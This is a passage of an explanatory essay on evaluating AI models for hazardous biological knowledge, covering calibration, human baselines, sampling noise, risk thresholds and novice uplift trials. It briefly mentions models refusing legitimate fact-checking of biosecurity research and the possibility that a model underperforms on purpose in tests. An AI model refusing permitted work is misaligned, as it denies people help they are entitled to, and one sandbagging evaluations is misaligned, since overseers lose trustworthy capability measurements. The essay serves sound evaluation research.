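LifeEval is unusual, however, because a model can work out the right level of confidence from facts about lifespans. Reasoning may help much less when a model has to judge whether its own memory is correct. In experiments by Mei and colleagues, more reasoning on graduate-level science questions raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. Overconfidence would have fallen by the full 10.8 points if confidence had stayed the same, so the models' confidence apparently rose along with their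 accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, more reasoning barely improved accuracy and made calibration worse. Averaged over all the paper's tests, calibration improved, despite the claim in its abstract that deeper reasoning increases overconfidence.

More recent models are still poorly calibrated on obscure facts. *MSQA* (2026) asked hard factual questions about many cultures and found that most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. ECE was 34 points for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting and 39 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These errors are many times larger than JEV's on WMDP, although the questions, formats and sources of confidence all differ.

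ConfidenceBench gives the clearest evidence that newer models' scores can improve for reasons other than higher accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5, yet its Brier score improved from 0.183 to 0.145. Claude Opus 4.6 was only 1.5 points more accurate than Opus 4.5, but its ECE halved. Reasoning effort mattered less. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, and its runs varied enough that even the difference between low and standard is uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shows that newer small models may not share the improvement.

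The prompt can change calibration as much as a new model generation does. When Han and colleagues asked o3 to explain its confidence, its calibration error on easy arithmetic fell from 24 points to 9, even though it did not give the explanation. Its accuracy did not change. The same request made no difference to three other OpenAI models.

Measured calibration also depends on the metric. From Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the Brier score improved while ECE got slightly worse. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares found that JEV also returns a "confidence" field, which rescales the top probability so that an even spread over the options counts as zero. Using that field as the probability would have given an overall ECE of 9.1 points instead of 3.4.

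A model's average confidence can match its accuracy even if the model can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short handwritten answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. GPT-4o was right 25% of the time with 86% confidence, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time with 64% confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy was therefore about 61 percentage points for GPT-4o and about 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across the study's four matching conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence had no detectable correlation with whether its answers were right. Three other models, including GPT-4o, were more confident when they were wrong.

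Average confidence in Lee's study ranged from 62% to 88% between models, so a confidence figure was a better guide to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was correct. The study used only three texts on one topic, which is a narrow basis for a general rule. A model's usual confidence also varies by task. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 64% in this study and 98% on the financial questions. Still, a reader who compares "90% sure" from two models may mostly be comparing how confident each model tends to be.

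## What can human answers supply as a yardstick?

Comparing models with one another does not show whether 20 points of overconfidence is a lot for questions this hard. People who answer the same questions provide an outside comparison. An evaluator can measure how often they are right, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and how much their answers vary. Reports that compare models with people usually give only an expert baseline for accuracy, which can't substitute for the other two measures. Ten specialists who all gave the same wrong answer with certainty would score zero, agree perfectly and be as overconfident as possible.

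### Novices who felt certain

Zhang and colleagues' uplift study, published in February 2026, has the fullest evidence on how sure people are when they take hazardous-knowledge tests. Ten participants, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered questions from six knowledge tests over two months, alternating between tasks on which they could and could not use AI models. Another 47 participants, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, with or without AI.

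Participants without AI could search the internet but had to avoid AI-written summaries of the results. Those with AI could consult several models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Test | Questions or tasks | Participants for each | Time limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Virology | 60 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Human pathogens | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
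| Molecular biology | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| World-Class Biology | 20 | 2 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 1 | 4 hours |
| Biology coding tasks | 3 | 15 | 5 hours |
| Long virology task | 1 | 15 | 13 hours |

Overall, access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of the accuracies. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the expert baseline of 22.2%. On the pathogen test, they scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, above the expert baseline of 31.0%. On molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%. The long virology task was the exception, as participants scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone had received the key research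 paper, so AI may have had less to add. In written comments, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had hindered them.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On molecular biology, AI alone scored 49.2%, almost twice what novices scored using it. The novices therefore often had access to better answers than they submitted, but failed to recognise them or never asked for them.

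Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best guess and a confidence from 1 to 100. Zhang and colleagues plotted average scores against confidence. The curves for participants with and without AI both lay below the diagonal, so both groups were overconfident. Above 40% confidence, participants with AI consistently scored higher than equally confident participants without it. Those who said they were 100% sure averaged about 0.45 out of 1 with AI and 0.35 without.

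Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI improved the match between confidence and performance. As with newer models on Humanity's Last Exam, some of the improvement would have come from higher accuracy alone. If a novice always says "80% sure", a rise in accuracy from 5% to 17% shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy from 75 points to 63. Participants with AI also reported higher confidence at every checkpoint, so their accuracy had to rise by more than their confidence for the match to improve.

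The ten-point difference at 100% confidence is less reliable than the number of answers suggests. The table implies 394 final answers on the six knowledge tests, or about 39 from each of the ten people, so one participant who usually felt certain could shift a curve noticeably. Mixing easy and hard tests could also make the novices look better at judging their own answers than they were, as it can for models.

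Most tests in the study had two participants per question, which is too few to show much about how novices' answers vary. If one of the two had AI and the other did not, no question on those tests has two answers from the same condition. The curves also cover only novices. Specialists' confidence on these tests appears to be unpublished, so it is unknown whether a virologist who gets 22% of the questions right can tell which of their answers are correct.

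### A large sample with one rating each

ConfidenceBench recorded a human confidence figure for every answer, but from only one person. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers a different skill with a far larger sample. It reanalysed data from 1,667 adults who had each judged whether 20 portraits were real photographs or AI-generated. The adults were right 85% of the time on average, ranging from 88.5% for people in their 20s to 65.9% for people in their 60s. The study then tested 19 models on 198 portraits from the same pool, with the same practice examples. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%.

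The paper's full title adds that models have not overtaken people's "calibration", but the paper mostly uses the word to mean the balance between two kinds of error. People recognised real photographs and AI images about equally well, at 85.7% and 84.7%. Many models heavily favoured one answer. Claude Fable 5, for example, detected all 132 AI images but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. Averaging explains part of this contrast, because the human figures are means over hundreds of people, whose individual leanings can cancel out, whereas each model's figures come from that model alone.

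The study's evidence on human confidence is weaker than its sample size suggests. Participants rated their own ability to detect AI images in a survey after the task. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.379 with accuracy, so people who trusted themselves more tended to do better. But the correlation would be the same if everyone had rated themselves 20 points higher, so it cannot show whether people were overconfident. It also cannot show whether a person knew which of their 20 judgements were doubtful. Age may explain part of the correlation if the older participants, who were less accurate, also rated themselves lower.

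The models gave a confidence figure for every portrait. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 29 points for Llama 4 Maverick and by 0.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. The latest models were well calibrated on average on this task. Kim and colleagues have no matching human figures, however, and call the comparison with people qualitative.

The sample does help show how much people differ in skill. Among the 764 participants in their 20s, scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With only 20 portraits each, equally skilled people would show a standard deviation of about 7 points by chance. About half the variance is therefore noise, and the real differences in skill have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the short test overstates how much people differ.

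### Why people's answers differ

Suppose an evaluator asks several people to name the largest lake in Europe. Some answer Ladoga, and others answer the Caspian Sea because they count it as a lake and as partly European. A few are guessing and would give another answer next week. The answers vary because people know different things, one person's answer can change from day to day, and the question is ambiguous.

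An evaluator can separate changes within one person from lasting differences between people by asking everyone twice. If 20% of people change their answer the second time, and two different people disagree 64% of the time, lasting differences account for the other 44 percentage points. These usually include differences caused by ambiguity, since people tend to keep their own reading of a question. To separate it out, the evaluator has to ask people how they understood the question, or reword it (say, to "the largest freshwater lake") and see whether they disagree less.

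There is little evidence on how often people contradict themselves. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), raters judged whether conversations were safe, and nineteen of them rated some of the same conversations in two phases of the study. Eleven disagreed with themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times, which was possible because raters answered 25 questions about each conversation. The questions were partly matters of opinion, and specialists may be more consistent on questions of fact. Participants in the uplift study also changed their minds between half-hourly guesses, but they were learning as they went, so the changes do not measure inconsistency alone.

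People can disagree sharply even when they work from the same text. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team each labelled 90 items after reading the same abstracts. They chose the same label 41–44% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.17, where 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Differences in skill and unclear categories may explain part of this. Five models labelled the same items and agreed with one another far more than any of them agreed with either set of human labels. As with automated graders, that agreement does not show that the models were right.

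Repeated samples from one model are comparable to one person answering the same question repeatedly. In the portrait study, repeating an identical prompt changed about 1.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 11.6% of GPT-5.4's. Each person took the test once, so the equivalent human figure is unknown. Variation among different people can't replace it, because people also differ in education. If ten samples from a model vary less than the answers of ten people, the model may still be no more consistent than any one of them.

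### Comparing a model's spread with people's

Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, compared the variety in models' writing with the variety in people's. They used four tasks for which several human versions of each text already existed: translating a sentence into German, simplifying a sentence, writing a story from a prompt, and continuing a conversation. For each input, they measured how much pairs of human texts differed in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, then did the same for pairs of texts from a model.

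The models varied too little on tasks that leave little freedom and too much on open-ended ones. In one example, ten translators rendered "reacted cautiously" in six ways, while all ten samples from the translation model used the same German phrase. In conversation, DialoGPT varied too much. When a speaker said they had to take a business call, all the people wrote some form of "go ahead", while the model's replies were mostly long statements, some barely coherent.

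The study also split the human texts for each input into two groups and compared them. The groups differed somewhat, as any two small samples would. Most models came fairly close to the human texts, but not as close as the two human groups were to each other. Giulianelli and colleagues note that their data mix variation within one writer with variation between writers, and that the collection method also matters. A writer asked for five replies, for example, may deliberately make them different.

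Differences in wording mostly don't matter in a hazardous-knowledge test, so the evaluator has to compare the options people chose, or group their free-text answers by meaning, before measuring how much the answers vary.

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, used single words, which are easier to compare. In their data, about 40 people had guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 English passages. For each point, they compared the words people chose with the words a model produced. Their measure, total variation distance, is

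$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w |p(w) - q(w)|,$$

where $p(w)$ is the share of people who chose word $w$ and $q(w)$ is the share of the model's samples with that word. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if no word appears in both sets.

The average distance from people was 0.64 for GPT-2 and 0.61 for the much larger BLOOM. These scores look worse than they are, because even a perfect imitation of human guessing would not have scored zero. When Ilia and Aziz divided the human guesses for each point into two halves, the halves were 0.42 apart. Much of that distance is sampling noise, since each half had only about 20 people.

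ChatGPT's answers were further from people's than the older models' were, with a distance of 0.76 when it was asked 40 separate times and 0.82 when it was asked once for a list of 40 words. Ilia and Aziz conclude that training on human feedback made the mismatch worse. These models are very old, so the figures can't be applied to the models of 2026. The human control is still worth copying, because without it nobody can tell how large a distance must be to count as unusual.

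### When the majority is not the answer key

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows why treating the majority answer as correct when measuring calibration can go wrong if people disagree. Its data consist of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs came from earlier datasets in which annotators had been close to evenly divided, so disagreement was common.

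A model that reproduces the human votes exactly can look underconfident. If 75 of 100 people say that a sentence follows, the model assigns that answer 75%. An evaluator who takes the majority answer as the truth will find that the model is right every time but only 75% confident, a gap of 25 points.

Baan and colleagues confirmed this on the data. The exact copy of the votes had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had one of 0.14. A standard correction reduced RoBERTa's error to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. They recommend comparing the model's probabilities with the human vote shares, question by question, whenever people inherently disagree.

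The argument assumes that no answer is correct independently of what people think, which is false for questions with a verified answer. Suppose that 75% of people choose the same answer on every question in a geography test, and that a model copies the vote shares. Whether the model's 75% confidence is well calibrated depends on how often the majority is right.

| Questions on which the majority is right | Model's confidence | Model's accuracy | Result |
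|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100% | 75% | 100% | Underconfident by 25 points |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | Well calibrated |
| 22% | 75% | 22% | Overconfident by 53 points |

The first row has the same numbers as the sentence-pair example, but here the 25-point gap is a real fault. The model could safely have been more confident, and anyone relying on its confidence would have doubted correct answers. ECE is therefore still a suitable measure on verified questions, and human votes are a poor target for a model's confidence.

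The objection applies again if the "verified" answer is only a majority opinion. For example, three specialists may have outvoted two on the answer to a test question about why a cake sank. If they disagreed because of the wording, the test's makers should rewrite the question. If they disagreed because the evidence is mixed, a single right-or-wrong mark overstates what anyone knows, and the evaluator should leave the question out of the calibration figures.

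### Ten bakers and one model answer

Variation in human answers can still be useful when an evaluator has only one model answer per question. Suppose ten expert bakers choose from four explanations for why a loaf collapsed in the oven. Six say it rose for too long, two say it had too little salt, one blames a cool oven and one too much water.

Ten bakers make 45 pairs. The six who chose the long rise make 15 pairs that agree, and the two who chose the salt make one more. Two randomly chosen bakers therefore agree in 16 cases out of 45, or 36% of the time. In general, if $n_k$ of $n$ experts choose option $k$, the agreement between pairs is

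$$A = \sum_k \frac{n_k(n_k - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Now a model answers once, with "too little salt". It agrees with two of the ten bakers, or 20%. That is less than 36%, but it does not show that the model tends to answer differently from bakers, since about one baker in five would have said the same. If the model's single answer had been "it rose for too long", its agreement would have been 60%.

Over many questions, these accidents average out. For each of 200 baking questions, the evaluator records the share of experts who agree with the model's one answer and the share of expert pairs who agree with each other. If the model answers like another expert, these two shares, averaged over the questions, should be about equal. The margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points if the questions all resemble the one about the loaf.

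Average agreement of 20% between the model and experts, against 36% between pairs of experts, would then be strong evidence that the model answers differently from experts. An average of 55% would mean that it gives the most popular answer more reliably than an individual expert does. A model that always chose the most popular answer would reach 60%, so agreeing with experts more often than they agree with each other doesn't make a model more like a typical expert.

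The evaluator should compare the two figures on the same questions, because experts agree more on some questions than on others. It also matters whether the same ten bakers answered all 200 questions. If they all trained at one school, they may share habits that other bakers lack, and the model's answers may differ from what that school teaches but not from what most bakers would say.

As with test scores, single samples cannot show whether the model is consistent. A model whose answers varied in the same proportions as the bakers' and a model with one fixed answer to each question could both agree with the experts 36% of the time on average.

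### Where agreement misleads

Specialists score about 22% on SecureBio's virology test. Since most of their answers are wrong, whether agreement with them suggests that a model is right depends on how their errors are distributed. A multi-select question with five statements has 32 possible answers. Suppose 22% of specialists give the right one and the rest are spread evenly over the other 31. The right answer would then match 22% of specialists and any particular wrong answer only 2.5%, so agreement would suggest that the model is right.

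But suppose 40% of the experts share a misconception and give the same wrong answer. A model with that misconception would agree with 40% of them, while a model that answered correctly would still agree with 22%. The evaluator would prefer the model that was wrong, and nobody could tell these two situations apart without an answer key.

When there is an answer key, the evaluator doesn't need agreement with experts to score the model's answers, but it can help explain the errors. For the questions the model got wrong, the evaluator can check how often experts made the same mistake. If they often did, the model may have learned a common misconception from experts' writing, or the key may be wrong. If they rarely did, the cause may be the wording of the options or the model's reasoning.

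Human doubt is also a poor reason to cap a model's confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61% on the virology test, so an average confidence of 61% would match its accuracy, while a specialist who scores 22% should be much less sure. Lowering the model's confidence to the specialists' level would make its calibration worse. Similarly, if the salt did make the loaf collapse, and the model is right 95% of the time when it is 95% sure, its confidence was appropriate even though eight of the ten bakers disagreed.

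Human agreement also does not justify high confidence. If all ten bakers had blamed the long rise, the estimated agreement would be 100%, but the cause could still have been the salt.

### How many people per question?

Most guidance on how many people to use comes from studies of subjective ratings, such as whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is safe. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. They recommend more than ten to capture the range of opinion, but more items instead if the evaluator only wants to compare models with the majority vote.

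This advice draws on simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). They compared a model that matched human ratings by design with a slightly worse one, and tested which ways of allocating a fixed number of ratings would reveal the difference. On every dataset, at least one measure could reveal it with 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than ten per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) had found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures, and that up to 100 could be worthwhile.

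*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about rankings, because rating each document once made them more stable than rating half as many documents twice. The two recommendations are compatible, since a ranking depends on averages over the whole test, while describing human opinion requires enough people to rate each item.

The same trade-off applies to experts on a knowledge test. Suppose an evaluator can collect 1,000 answers, two experts agree 40% of the time on average, and the agreement rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions. If different people answer each question, the margins of error are roughly as follows.

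| Questions | Experts per question | Margin on average agreement | Margin on a 60% share for one question |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 2 | 4 points | Too wide to be useful |
| 100 | 10 | 5 points | 30 points |
| 25 | 40 | 8 points | 15 points |

Two experts per question are enough to estimate how often experts agree in general, but they give almost no information about how opinion divides on a particular question. Even ten experts give only a rough estimate of that division. If six of ten bakers blame the long rise, the share among all bakers could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%.

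These margins are too narrow if the same few people answer many questions, because one person's habits affect all of their answers. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by tracking who gave each rating. On a set of toxicity ratings, where the same people rated comments in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to distinguish two models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On a set of chatbot conversations, most measures needed 40 to 100 raters per item. In the uplift study, ten people answered nearly all the knowledge questions, so the margins should come from resampling people as well as questions.

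None of these numbers transfers directly to expert tests, where most questions should have a right answer and each reply takes much longer. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question on SecureBio's tests, so 1,000 answers could take 250 to 500 hours. To measure accuracy and calibration, an evaluator would usually do best to spread that time over many questions and many people, with one or two answers per question, and to record the expert's confidence in each answer. To measure variability, ten or more experts could answer a random selection of 30 questions. With ten experts, that would take 75 to 150 hours. Asking some of them again a few weeks later would show how often they change their answers.

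The choice of people matters as much as the number. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. That sample suits a comparison with people in general, but a hazardous-knowledge test may need specialists, to show what expertise achieves, and novices, to show what people would get right without it.

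In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to describe who supplied a human baseline, how the developers recruited those people and got them to perform at their best, how well they did, and how their test differed from the model's. The standard's checklist for human baselines does not mention confidence or agreement between people, so a report could satisfy it and still provide only the accuracy yardstick.

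## How do sampling noise and misplaced confidence bear on the judgement of danger?

Developers and evaluators often compare a model's score with a threshold, such as the expert baseline, to decide whether the model needs more testing or stronger safeguards. One sample per question may be enough if the score is far from the threshold.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% on the virology test, 39 points above the expert baseline of about 22%. With one answer to each of the 322 questions, the margin of error would have been about five points, so a single run would have been enough to show that the model outscores the experts. A model that scored 24% on a 300-question test would have about the same margin. Its average on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 29%, so the evaluator could not say whether it was better or worse than the experts.

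More samples would help only a little. If the sampling noise were 0.08 and the average stayed at 24%, ten samples per question would show that the model scores above 22% on this test's questions, but the margin for new questions would still be almost four points.

The expert baseline also has a margin of error. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen experts each took part of the virology test. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error would be about five points on their average and about seven on the two-point lead. This is why McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the uncertainty in human scores as well as in model scores.

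They also expect the maximum score, along with the mean, to be informative in most cases, because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. But the maximum rises with the number of runs. On the 300-question geography test described earlier, the best of ten runs would typically be almost three points above the average through noise alone. A best score is therefore hard to interpret unless the number of runs is reported, and comparing it with the experts' average favours the model.

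### Missed dangers and false alarms

If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the developer may release it with weak safeguards. The developer can later restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

A false alarm wastes money and time, and it can lead to safeguards that obstruct legitimate work. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia, gives a small example of such obstruction. Turner tried to use AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research, but nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner ended up checking the facts by hand.

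Let $M$ be the cost of missing a dangerous capability, $F$ the cost of a false alarm, and $q$ the probability that the model has the capability. If precautions would prevent the harm, they are worth taking when $qM > (1-q)F$, or

$$q > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 5%. Nobody knows the true ratio for biological weapons, but most people would consider a miss far worse than a false alarm.

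The ratio also affects which end of the confidence interval an evaluator should compare with the threshold. If false alarms were worse than misses, the evaluator might call for safeguards only when the whole interval was above the threshold. If misses are worse, the evaluator should call for further testing or safeguards unless the whole interval is below it. The table applies both rules to a test of 300 questions with one sample each and a threshold of 22%.

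| Score | 95% interval | Act only if the lower end is above 22% | Act if the upper end is above 22% |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 15% | 11–19% | No | No |
| 19% | 15–23% | No | Yes |
| 24% | 19–29% | No | Yes |
| 28% | 23–33% | Yes | Yes |

The two rules give developers opposite incentives. On a test with only 50 questions, a score of 28% would have an interval of 16–40%. Under the lower-end rule, a developer who wanted to avoid safeguards would benefit from that short test. Under the upper-end rule, the wide interval would count against the model, giving the developer a reason to pay for more questions or samples.

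A high score can be a reason to act without showing that the model is dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues distinguish results that "rule out" a capability from results that "rule it in". In their invented example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting, because the test is much easier than the real work. A higher score is only minor evidence of that skill and calls for more testing. They recommend that evaluators choose these score ranges before running the test.

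Sampling noise can weaken a test's ability to rule out danger. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability. Models with the capability exceed the test's threshold 95% of the time, and models without it do so 30% of the time. If this model exceeds the threshold, the chance that it has the capability rises to 44%. If it stays below, the chance falls to 1.8%, and the evaluator can stop under the 5% rule. But if noise means that dangerous models exceed the threshold only 85% of the time, a model that stays below it still has a 5.1% chance of being dangerous, so the evaluator can't stop.

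Evaluators sometimes agree about the danger but disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, covers the risks of models that do AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger.

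### What novices achieved in a laboratory

A high test score is more worrying if novices can use what the model knows. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it was unclear whether novices could turn such answers into laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested this, conducted by the research nonprofit Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on a series of laboratory tasks without human guidance.

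The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all the participants. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

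This is evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't show that AI was useless. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could substantially change the main result. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit on that outcome only if more than 20% of the people with AI had finished, over three times the rate in the other group.

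Active Site estimates that novices with AI complete all the core tasks at between 0.69 and 2.4 times the rate of novices without it. The upper end matters most to someone who is more worried about missing a danger. Even at 2.4 times the rate, only about 16% of novices with AI would have finished the core tasks within eight weeks.

The benefit was small partly because the models often gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The participants seem to have noticed that the models were less useful than they had hoped. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

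Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reported a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. They examined a planning decision in one task, which participants could make entirely on a computer. The original study had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this decision as choosing correctly, but the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their final attempt.

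Twelve people succeeded at the task. That is 21% of 56, which suggests that a lack of manual skill was the main obstacle, but it is also 41% of 29, so bad plans must account for many of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as the upper limit on the hands-on success rate, because people who chose bad plans might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and they expect future trials to find more uplift, so the 2025 result offers little reassurance about today's models. But better advice may not produce equally large gains in the laboratory, and only another trial with people can measure them.

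### Can better calibration make a model more dangerous?

The novices in the trial had trouble telling good advice from bad. A model with more informative confidence could have helped them, which suggests that better calibration might increase the danger even if the model's answers were no more accurate.

If a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and its confidence is informative, 45 of the 50 answers it is most sure of might be right, compared with only 15 of the other 50. Acting on the 50 most confident answers, rather than 50 chosen at random, would then cut a user's errors from about 20 to five, although the model's test score would still be 60%.

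A user needs discrimination to choose between answers, and calibration to know how far to trust the chosen ones. If the model assigns 99% confidence to the good half of its answers and 95% to the rest, an attentive user can still separate the two halves, but may wrongly think the second half is safe to use.

The benefit can be large in a project with several steps. Suppose restoring an old clock takes five steps, and each depends on one answer from the model. On average, half of these answers come from the confident group. The restorer has time to check about half the answers in books, and checking an answer raises its chance of being right to 90% if it was lower.

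| What the restorer does | Chance that all five answers are right |
|---|---:|
| Uses every answer unchecked | 8% |
| Checks half the answers at random | 24% |
| Checks the answers the model was less sure of | 59% |

These figures assume independent errors. The same arithmetic would apply to someone with a harmful aim. An evaluator who looked only at the 60% test score would not see the difference between the second and third rows.

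One reply is that people may ignore a model's confidence. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' uplift study were overconfident even with AI, and often scored lower than the models alone. A restorer who copies every answer has an 8% chance of success however informative the model's confidence is. But people's disregard for confidence offers less protection when a model carries out the whole task as an agent, because the model's own confidence could determine which answers it checks.

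Users can make up for some poor calibration by comparing several models, but a novice has to think of doing this and judge whether the answers really agree. If two models each get 60% of four-option questions right, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they will agree on 41% of the questions and be right on 87% of those. Real models share many errors, so their agreement is less reliable. Participants in the Active Site trial could consult models from three companies and still often used bad plans.

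Calibration also helps legitimate users, who far outnumber attackers. A student can look up the answers given with low confidence, and someone supervising an AI system can spend more time on the work where its confidence is lowest. Evaluators benefit too, because informative confidence can help them distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge. A developer that deliberately made its model's confidence unreliable would make misuse somewhat harder but lose these benefits. Refusals and access restrictions are a better way to reduce misuse because they can target hazardous requests.

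None of these replies shows that calibration has no effect on the danger. How much it adds is unknown, because the Active Site trial did not vary how the models expressed confidence. Evaluators can still measure the part that depends on the model by reporting the accuracy of its most confident answers next to its overall score. A model may underperform on purpose, so low scores with low confidence do not prove that it lacks the capability.

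### From a score to a claim of safety

Critics have complained that developers publish evaluation results without explaining why those results mean a model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues found that many reports omit how the results informed the developer's judgement. In 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests but was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It did not say what results would show that a model had crossed that line. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area and published scores from six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human scores for comparison.

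The number of attempts can greatly affect such claims. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, based on one attempt per task. When it recalculated the result to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. As with Meta's cybersecurity challenges, the higher figure is the better guide only if a user can recognise a successful attempt. Anyone who reports only one of these figures should explain why it suits the threat in question.

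The problem also arises outside biology. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which discusses the risk that people lose control of AI systems, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make structured safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. A precise score doesn't solve this problem, because the dispute is about how to get from the score to a safety claim.

Turner's review is mainly about that step, examining what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. It draws on research into benchmarks, human uplift trials, attempts to remove hazardous knowledge from models, and developers' safety frameworks. The capability a test measures leads to actual harm only if someone wants to cause harm, gets useful answers past the safeguards, recognises which ones are right and carries them out.

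Sampling noise is often the smallest uncertainty in this chain. With one sample per question, a virology score of 61% would have an interval of roughly 56% to 66%. Active Site's estimate of uplift ranges from 0.69 to 2.4, more than a threefold difference, and applies to models that are now over a year old. Drawing more samples on the virology test would not narrow the uplift range.

Results from one setting may also not carry over to another. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, adds that moving from a single model to a larger system or a group of agents introduces many more sources of variation. A narrow confidence interval from one setting does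 not account for this added variation.

### What a report should state

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. SecureBio, which helped develop it, describes what it asks evaluators to disclose and how SecureBio complies:

- which versions of the model they could test, and whether that access was sufficient
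- who funded the work, and any other conflicts of interest
- who controlled the methods, analysis and conclusions
- which tests they ran, with what settings and results
- whether anything was redacted, and whether the redactions affect the conclusions

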